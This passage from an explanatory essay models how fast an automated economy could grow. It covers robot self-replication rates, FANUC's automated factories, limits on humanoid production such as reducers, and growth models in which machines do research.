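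Energy could also slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. If the economy had to run entirely on electricity from nuclear plants, the doubling time at round-the-clock operation would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years, not counting construction delays. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would be 1.5 years. A commenter on Binder's post on the online forum LessWrong objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

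Tables for 18 developed countries give similar growth rates, so the result is not peculiar to American industry. Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital, and both teams use capital data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Industry could grow faster if it changed its methods. In the third part of the series, Binder removes the offices and other services that exist only for human workers, considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets the automated economy use older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less capital per ton, which makes it the better choice when robots provide cheap labour. The growth rate Binder calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947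 because industry replaced workers with machines. He estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with the best mix of methods, but he is unsure how cheap equipment can become and how well goods from different decades can be compared.

### The first build-out

All these rates describe an economy that already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. The United States has more homes, shops and hospitals than that mix, and fewer machine makers. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with 71 broader industries and keeps consumption at today's level. He tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs power and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

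Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. At today's working hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. If factories run round the clock, those times fall to 2.4 and 1.4 years. If factories run round the clock, half of output is saved and construction delays average half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

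Demolishing existing buildings and reusing their materials would gain at most a few months, because most of the buildings are in use or of little use to industry. Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not help, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

Binder's calculation finds the fastest path that the available machines allow, as if one planner directed all investment and knew what every industry would need years later. Real investors would make mistakes and start late. But firms may have automated many factories before robots can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

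### Experience curves

The estimates above hold r constant, but production usually gets cheaper with practice. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls each time total production to date doubles. If every kind of capital cost half as much to build, the same machines could build twice as much of it each year, so r would double and the doubling time would roughly halve.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they collected curves for other products.

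| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The next table uses the figure for the whole economy and starts with a doubling time of one year.

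| Doublings so far | Years elapsed | Time for the next doubling | Size of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 year | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 months | 8 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3 months | 64 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 6 weeks | 512 |
| 12 | 5.63 | 3 weeks | 4,096 |
| 30 | 5.99 | 9 hours | about 1 billion |

Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the group before, so the total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years. The capital stock would become infinite at the end of the sixth year, which makes this hyperbolic growth. If the doubling time shrank smoothly instead of in steps, the stock would become infinite after 4.8 years.

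Physical limits must eventually stop doubling times from shrinking. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, or 30 doublings. When they extend the experience curves that far, they get doubling times from a few days to less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so the fastest curve must fail long before then. They base their limit on animals with brains, which show that complex things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

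A fixed construction delay is enough to prevent the singularity. Suppose that capital starts to produce τ years after the economy commits resources to it. Binder shows in the third part of his series that the growth rate g then satisfies

g = r e^(−gτ)

If the delay τ is half a year and r is 0.8, growth is 59 percent a year, instead of 80 percent with no delay. Raising r tenfold raises growth only about fourfold, to 240 percent. Output could still accelerate as r rose, but it would stay finite at every date unless the delay kept shrinking.

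The experience curves also have to apply to the whole capital stock. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free shortens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.1 years, because they make up very little of the capital. Robot makers have produced few units so far, so they can double their cumulative production many times within a few years. Builders and steelmakers have been producing for a century, so doubling their cumulative production takes much longer and their costs fall more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that capital with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest.

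Falling costs also depend on new ideas. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which would weaken forecasts based on self-reinforcing research. The acceleration in the table depends on research, but Binder's yearly doubling does not, since he keeps technology fixed.

### Physical output and GDP

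Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product (GDP). GDP adds up goods and services according to their prices, and an automated industry would change prices drastically. Suppose people spend a fifth of their income on manufactured goods and the rest on services that only people can provide. If manufactured output doubles every year while services stay constant, there are 32 times as many goods after five years.

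If the price of goods falls as fast as their output rises, people keep spending a fifth of their income on them. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so GDP would grow by about 15 percent a year and double in five years. The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year. If people spent only 5 percent of their income on goods, GDP would grow by 3.5 percent a year, not far above the rate in rich countries over the past century.

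The gap between growth in physical output and growth in GDP is smaller while investors are buying machines, because investment counts towards GDP. In an economy that reinvests half of its output, machines make up a large share of spending, so GDP grows fast too. The gap is widest when people consume nearly everything, but then there is less investment to sustain the doubling. Binder prefers physical output because it determines how many weapons, houses and power plants a country can build.

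### Objections to the estimates

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He writes that this prediction may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". He expects that slow adoption, regulation and a few tasks that machines cannot do will delay the growth but not stop it.

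Demand could also limit growth. A reader of Binder's post asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that factories can grow without consumers, for example in an arms race, which has no upper limit on cost. The first agreed that this was possible but doubted that it was the normal course of an economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumers could absorb three or more doublings. After that, growth would depend on whether governments and companies keep reinvesting to stay ahead of rivals. If two equal economies can each grow by 80 percent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

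The sharpest technical disagreement under the post was about advanced computer chips. One reader thought chip production could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex, has long lead times, and might not speed up enough with extra spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. The reader was not convinced. An input-output table represents each industry by one average production method, so it cannot show a shortage of a single kind of machine within an industry. Binder conceded that he had not investigated chips in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden within a larger industry.

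## Robot production today and what limits it

The one-year doubling estimates assume robots that can do every job. No such robots exist yet, but in some factories robots already do much of the work of making other robots.

### Robots that make robot arms

FANUC, a Japanese company, makes robot arms, machine tools, and the motors and electronics that control them. In its corporate profile, FANUC (2025) writes that it uses many of its own robots to assemble new ones. Automated equipment carries each finished robot to a test area, where it goes through automatic tests and a period of continuous running.

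Many of the parts come from similar factories. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in 2018 with 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. Some robots pick raw pieces out of a jumbled bin, and others use cameras to find each piece and load it into a machine tool. If a camera fails to detect a piece, the robot tries again instead of stopping the line. A large robot then holds the part while a small one removes its rough edges. Driverless vehicles connect these stages, and a conveyor takes the parts to the robot factory next door.

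According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots also do every step in making the amplifiers that drive the motors, from mounting circuit boards to testing. They cast, bend and paint other parts. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* dates the company's first attempt at full automation to 2000, when it began making the metal cabinets for its robot controllers.

People still do some of the work. FANUC lists visual inspection and screw inspection as hard to automate. Workers share the heavy assembly of its moulding and cutting machines with collaborative robots, which are designed to work beside people. According to the undated trade page Industrial Automation India, people also maintain, program and supervise the robots. The page claims that production lines can run unattended for 30 days, while FANUC itself says only that they can run unattended for long hours, including nights and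 weekends. People often have to teach the robots again when parts or production conditions change, which the trade publication Seisanzai Japan considers a major barrier to wider use.

These are mostly FANUC's own descriptions, written partly for customers who might buy the same robots. They show a high degree of automation inside the factory, but self-replicating capital would also have to make the raw pieces delivered to it. FANUC still depends on suppliers. Chiang (2026) reports in *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* that FANUC's orders rose 37 percent to a record 281.9 billion yen in the first quarter of its financial year, but that rising costs and supply bottlenecks limited the increase in its forecast of yearly operating profit to about 3 percent.

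### Humanoids

Makers of humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are at a much earlier stage. RoboFab, the factory of the American company Agility, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. Agility's target is 10,000 a year with 500 staff. Denain and Rivière note that robotic arms already help to make other robots, but they treat humanoids that build robots as a future possibility.

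Estimates of how many humanoid robots the world made in 2025 vary widely. Denain and Rivière put production at about 16,000. The research firm Interact Analysis counts more than 20,000, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). The consultancy Omdia reports that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped over 5,100, or 39 percent of the market, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). That share implies total shipments of about 13,000.

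The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts only about 7,000 humanoids sold. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers a sample of suppliers and includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres, so smaller models explain part of the gap with higher counts.

Interact Analysis finds that only about 10 percent of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly small trials. The rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment. IFR says that in many current applications a person has to steer the robot remotely, and that companies lack a strong business case for humanoids, particularly in industry.

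In a separate report on what robots can do, Epoch AI finds that they are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do between a quarter and five sixths of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. That range includes one half, the threshold in Ray and Mookherjee's example above which the robot industry could replicate itself. But the range applies only to tasks the robot has learned. Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots would need that ability to do all the different jobs in a robot factory.

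### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimate output and doubling times for five kinds of robot. The last column converts their doubling times to yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
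| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust this extrapolation, because output started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They find the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, since companies buy those for inspection and security.

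Most industrial robots are arms. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in use rose by 9 percent, or roughly 400,000, to 5 million, so about 200,000 of the new robots must have replaced old ones. New robots added about 13 percent to the stock and retirements removed about 4 percent. At these rates, the stock doubles about every eight years.

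China installed 354,000 of these robots, almost 60,000 more than in 2024, while installations in the rest of the world were roughly flat. IFR expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 percent a year.

Even in manufacturing, workers far outnumber robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, with a high of 1,066 in South Korea. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. That is about 0.3 percent of the $5.4 trillion in buildings and equipment that American manufacturers own.

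These growth rates are not estimates of the replication rate, r. Sales of robot arms grow slowly because demand for today's arms is limited. Humanoid output can double every six months because the industry is tiny and gets its workers, parts and factories from a much larger economy.

### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière look at wars to see how fast output might grow if robots suddenly became far more useful. The table gives the factor by which output multiplied each year, before and after demand jumped. The last column divides the second factor by the first.

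| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

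Denain and Rivière use a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of roughly five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

They then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year. Reaching 30 million would require output to grow more than fivefold every year, faster than in any case in the table.

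Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but robot companies cannot expect governments to do the same for robots. However, a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any wartime programme. Denain and Rivière don't know which of these differences matters more, so they also calculate what factories and suppliers could deliver.

### Building the factories

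The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is no object, although 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more.

An American project is moving more slowly. In March 2026, FANUC America (2026) announced a $90 million building in Michigan, due for completion in late 2027. When it is finished, the company will have only the space for a "potential expansion" of robot manufacturing. Converting an existing car plant is quicker. Ford's Louisville plant switched from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

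At 60 percent of its target output, RoboFab would make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the figure for car factories. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 workers and running them 40,000 to 120,000. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 instead gives nearly 800,000 for operations, but Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot.

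If humanoids could do the work, even a need for 800,000 workers would be a small obstacle. At one robot per worker, 8 percent of a single year's output would be enough to staff the factories. This estimate excludes the people who make the parts.

### Reducers and other parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's joint has to move slowly and lift heavy loads. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 60 turns a minute with almost 50 times the torque. Humanoids need a reducer at every major joint, usually 20 to 40 of them.

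Reducers are currently the tightest limit on humanoid production. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit joints that bear heavy loads, such as the hips, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. A humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the 2025 output. By comparison, the world makes 7 billion cameras a year.

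The next table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply, and how much that output would have to grow to supply 10 million.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Torque sensors, or sensors of joint position | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
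| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7 times |
| Lead screws or ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2 times |

Making more planetary and cycloidal reducers would therefore raise the limit only to a million humanoids. Strain wave reducers would then run short, followed by sensors. Denain and Rivière assume that every part goes into humanoids, although other industries need these parts too. But public data on several parts is scarce, and they think they have probably underestimated the output of sensors, screws and motors.

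Dexterous hands would tighten the limit. Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If other makers copied this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, many of them much smaller than suppliers usually make. But warehouse work may not need such hands, and better software has let simple grippers do some precise tasks.

Reducers are easier to make than computer chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. Current expansion plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that a jump in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

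### The first years of a build-out

Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output at the end of 2030, again supposing that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Kind of robot | Clearly or probably achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
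| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The middle column is their central estimate for quadrupeds, and they consider 20 million plausible but close to the most the supply of reducers could support. Making over 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well, and a billion drones looks hard to reach in three years. The humanoid figures are lower than those based on wartime growth because much of 2028 would go into building factories, and parts suppliers would need a year or two to catch up.

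If humanoid output rose at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, companies would have built about 7.5 million humanoids by then. If the same growth continued, the total would pass 20 million about nine months later. That is close to Binder's simulation of an American build-out, in which the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If output reached only 3 million a year, the total would be about 3 million at the end of 2030 and would pass 20 million two years later. Billions of people do physical work, so in either case people would still do most of it during the first years.

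Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that advanced AI could speed this up by directing the work. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Forethought guesses that AI direction could make human workers ten times as productive, and any such gain would come in these same years. Even a small part of it could let factories and suppliers expand faster than Denain and Rivière estimate.

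They also leave out robots that help to build factories, parts and other robots. They expect such robots to shorten their timelines only after the first few waves of production, because too few capable ones would exist before then. Their scenario depends on a leap in what robots can do, and they do not estimate how likely that leap is by the end of 2027.

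## Automated research in models of growth

Any leap in what robots can do would have to come from research, as would the better designs that raise the replication rate, r. If machines did the research, adding machines would also speed up these improvements. Growth models describe this with an equation for the production of ideas, and their results depend mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

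### The ideas equation

Charles Jones introduced the standard version of the equation in 1995:

growth rate of A = c A^(−β) R^λ

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers find ideas ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they find them only about three times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers achieve to one eighth.

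The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. That requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, so in the long run research effort grows only as fast as the population. The steady growth rate is then λ/β times the population growth rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

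### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers. They found it falling sharply everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

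If λ is 1, research productivity equals c A^(−β), so comparing its fall with the rise in A gives β. Trammell and Korinek use this work to put λ/β at about one third for the economy as a whole. Research effort must then grow by 3 percent a year to keep A growing by 1 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek note that the number of people in semiconductor research grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which makes λ/β about 5 for chips, much higher than the economy-wide ratio. At a ratio of 5, 18 times the research effort eventually makes technology 1.9 million times better, compared with 2.6 times at the economy-wide ratio. The estimate for chips is too high if chip makers also benefited from research in other industries, since it counts only their own researchers.

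The economy-wide figure may be too low. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. They estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without this effect.

These studies measure only the ratio λ/β. A ratio of one third fits λ = 1 and β = 3, but it also fits λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

### Machines do the research and people make the goods

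Language models can already help with much of what scientists do, while robots still struggle with physical work, so research could become automatic before production does. To study this case, Trammell and Korinek simplify production to Y = AL, where A is output per worker and the number of workers limits output. Investors put a steady share of output into machines, so the stock of machines K rises in proportion to AL. If machines replace people in research, K takes the place of R:

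growth of A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. If λ is greater than β, this more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is hyperbolic even though people still do all the production. If λ equals β, growth is exponential with a constant population. If λ is smaller than β, growth falls toward zero unless the population grows.

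In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones reach a mathematical singularity by the same route. In the notation used here, they set λ to 1 and assume that β is less than 1. An economy-wide ratio of one third would make β about 3, so on that estimate automated research alone does not sustain growth.

With automation and a growing population, output per worker grows steadily at λ/(β−λ) times the rate of population growth. If λ/β is one third and the population grows by 1 percent a year, automation raises growth in output per worker from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio, it raises growth from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

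### The surge along the way

Growth could be fast for a while before it settles at its new rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of Nvidia chips in use had doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the number of virtual researchers would grow tenfold in less than three years.

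The table shows the effect of a sudden, permanent tenfold increase in research effort. Technology grows by 1 percent a year before the increase. Both versions have a ratio of one third.

| Years after the increase | Growth of A (λ = 1, β = 3) | Level of A | Growth of A (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) | Level of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.36 | 2.6% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.59 | 2.1% | 1.30 |
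| 20 | 1.4% | 1.91 | 1.6% | 1.56 |

The height of the surge therefore depends on λ, which the estimates leave open.

If research effort kept doubling every ten months, it would grow by 83 percent a year with continuous compounding. At a ratio of one third, that would support growth in A of about 28 percent a year. This growth could not last, because in this model people still have to build the chips. But information processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so spending on it could multiply many times before the number of workers became the limit.

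Trammell and Korinek also point out that the surge could have permanent effects. Some of the additional research would go into robots that can do production work, and once those existed, the economy would no longer depend on the number of workers.

Aghion and colleagues consider a more gradual change in which machines take over research one task at a time. The tasks complement one another, so the ones left to people limit overall progress. Automating one batch of tasks raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to increasing the number of researchers by 2 percent a year.

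Aghion and colleagues conclude that this could sustain growth without an increase in population. But it requires the number of machines to grow faster than the effective number of researchers. With a constant population and λ at 1, that happens only if β is below 1. If β is 3, there are eventually too few machines for all the tasks they could do, and steady growth cannot exceed half the rate of population growth, which is what fully automated research would give.

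### Machines do part of the research and part of the production

Next, suppose that both production and research use some machines and some people, and that the population is constant:

Y ∝ A K^α

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ

A is again the technology level of the Cobb-Douglas function, and ξ is the exponent on capital in research. If the number of machines doing research rises by 1 percent, the rate of discovery rises by ξ percent.

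With a steady share of output going into machines, K is proportional to Y, and so to A K^α. Dividing both sides by K^α gives K^(1−α) ∝ A, which means

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

At today's α of one third, technology that is 1 percent better leads to 1.5 percent more machines. Putting this into the ideas equation gives

growth of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) > β, or equivalently if α > 1 − ξ/β. With β = 3 and ξ = 1, α has to exceed two thirds, which is twice its present value. Halving the role of machines in research raises this threshold.

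| λ/β | Threshold for α if machines do all the research (ξ = λ) | Threshold for α if ξ is half of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (whole economy) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3/5 (constant researcher ability) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 (semiconductors) | any α | any α |

At a ratio of three fifths, fully automated research would need only slightly more automation in production than there is today. The threshold also depends on how technology is defined. If the estimate of 3 for β refers to output per worker, as in the previous model, the equivalent value for A here is 4.5, and the threshold in the top row rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

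Growth would speed up well before the threshold. If β is 3, λ and ξ are 1, and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the steady growth rate of output per person is 1 percent a year when α is one third, 2 percent when α is 0.5, 5 percent when it is 0.6 and 20 percent when it is 0.65.

Aghion and colleagues interpret α and ξ as the shares of production tasks and research tasks that machines can do. In one of their examples, α, ξ and β are all a half, and growth is hyperbolic even though people still do half of the tasks. This result requires σ between tasks to be 1. If σ is below 1, which they think is more natural, machines have to take over every task before growth can become hyperbolic.

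### Checking the condition

The derivation above assumes that K keeps pace with output. When growth accelerates, the stock of machines lags behind, so the condition needs a proper proof. Aghion and colleagues published one, but it contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a shorter proof, which the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote at his request.

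The proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β. This removes the diminishing returns from each equation, and, leaving aside wear on the machines, the yearly increases become

increase in k ∝ a^(1/β)

increase in a ∝ k^(ξ/(1−α))

Each quantity now depends only on the other. Combining the equations shows that a eventually rises at least as fast as a power of itself. This power is greater than 1, which makes growth hyperbolic, exactly when ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. Wear does not change this condition, because it rises only in proportion to k and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

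The proof also yields a measure that Jones calls the loop gain:

loop gain = 1/(1−α) × ξ/β

A 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 1/(1−α) percent more machines. A 1 percent increase in machines lets technology rise by ξ/β percent before its growth slows to the earlier rate. The product of these two effects is the gain, the further percentage improvement in technology that follows from each 1 percent improvement. With α at one third, ξ at 1 and β at 3, the gain is 0.5, so a 1 percent improvement brings about a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent including the first. If α were three quarters, the gain would be 1.33, and each round would be larger than the one before.

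### Machines do all the production

In a fully automated economy, α is 1 and output is Y = rK, so r takes the place of the technology level and the factor 1/(1−α) becomes infinite. Any positive ξ then produces hyperbolic growth, whatever the value of β.

In the earlier robot economy, r rose by a fixed 10 percent a year and growth accelerated without reaching a singularity. Here, the growth of r depends on the number of machines. When that number grows at a steady rate, r's growth rate approaches ξ/β times that rate. A higher r makes the number of machines grow faster, which in turn makes r grow faster.

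This feedback can be very slow at first. In the earlier example, the stock of machines initially grows by 20 percent a year. If ξ is 0.1 and β is 3, r rises by about 0.7 percent a year, and the stock's growth rate takes about six years to rise from 20 to 21 percent. If ξ is 1, the same change takes about seven months.

### Why machines might get more out of research

All these thresholds use exponents estimated from human researchers. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the exponents might be more favourable for machines.

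Copying AI models avoids the fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe. A growing human research workforce has to take in less able people, but a laboratory can run as many copies of its best AI model as its computers can support. Their ratio of three fifths may therefore be a better guide to automated research than one third.

Machines can also work together more closely than human researchers, who have separate brains and exchange information slowly, by speech and writing. Additional computing power can go into one larger system, so λ might be higher. Trammell and Korinek compare the usual estimates to judging the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone has to live on a separate farm, with no laboratories or cities.

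A larger system could also search more widely. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat a discovery as a useful combination of existing ideas. If the world has A ideas, each researcher can draw on A^q of them, where q is between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5 and there are 100 ideas, a researcher knows ten of them, which can form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. With 10,000 ideas, a researcher knows 100, which is 1 percent of the total instead of 10 percent. Economists call the growing difficulty of keeping up with existing ideas the "burden of knowledge". The number of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8 to 9 percent a year.

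In this model, AI search tools raise q by finding existing work relevant to a problem. In the example with 100 ideas, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a researcher about 16 ideas and 59,000 combinations. Most combinations are useless, and many of the useful ones have already been found, so another parameter determines how well researchers turn combinations into discoveries. When this parameter is zero, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. The model then reduces to the ideas equation with β equal to 1 − q, so better search lowers β. When the parameter is positive, discoveries rise with a power of the number of combinations, and ideas eventually become easier to find as knowledge accumulates. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that deep learning could help researchers predict which combinations are worth testing.

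Aghion and colleagues accept that an AI might be able to master far more existing knowledge than a person can, which would ease the burden of knowledge. But ideas may also get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones. In that case, they write, AI could make researchers better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas are left to find.

Research on AI itself has had unusually high returns. According to a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. This implies a λ/β above 1 for software, so the number of virtual researchers could in principle grow explosively even on existing chips. Whether this growth would speed up the rest of the economy depends on how much progress in one field helps others.

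Research may also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs in use. Trammell and Korinek think that much of the recent progress in AI came from using the vast amount of text on the internet, and that further progress may need records of what people learn on the job. If so, even a huge number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for data. This scarce input would grow with economic output rather than with computing power, as in the model where people still make the goods.

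### If research has to happen in sequence

The number of researchers has risen greatly for more than a century while the growth rate has stayed about the same. Semi-endogenous models attribute this to ideas getting harder to find. Fully endogenous models explain it in other ways, and in these models a fixed population can sustain constant growth. If the fully endogenous models are right, automated research may have little effect on the long-run growth rate.

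One explanation is that more researchers hardly help, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. Trammell and Korinek model this as a ceiling on growth, however many researchers there are. Automation then only brings growth to the ceiling sooner. Such an economy would have λ and β close to zero, and the estimates of λ/β cannot rule that out.

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell finds a version of this fairly plausible, since no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. With such a ceiling, growth would still accelerate under full automation, as in the earlier robot economy where r rose at a fixed rate, but it would not be hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek add that machines might raise the ceiling, for example if faster computers shortened experiments, but they consider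 the size of this effect unknown.

### If more researchers only mean more products

Many endogenous models assume instead that a larger population develops more kinds of goods, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Each product improves at a constant rate, and output grows at a constant rate too. Inventors choose new products because they need a monopoly to recover their costs.

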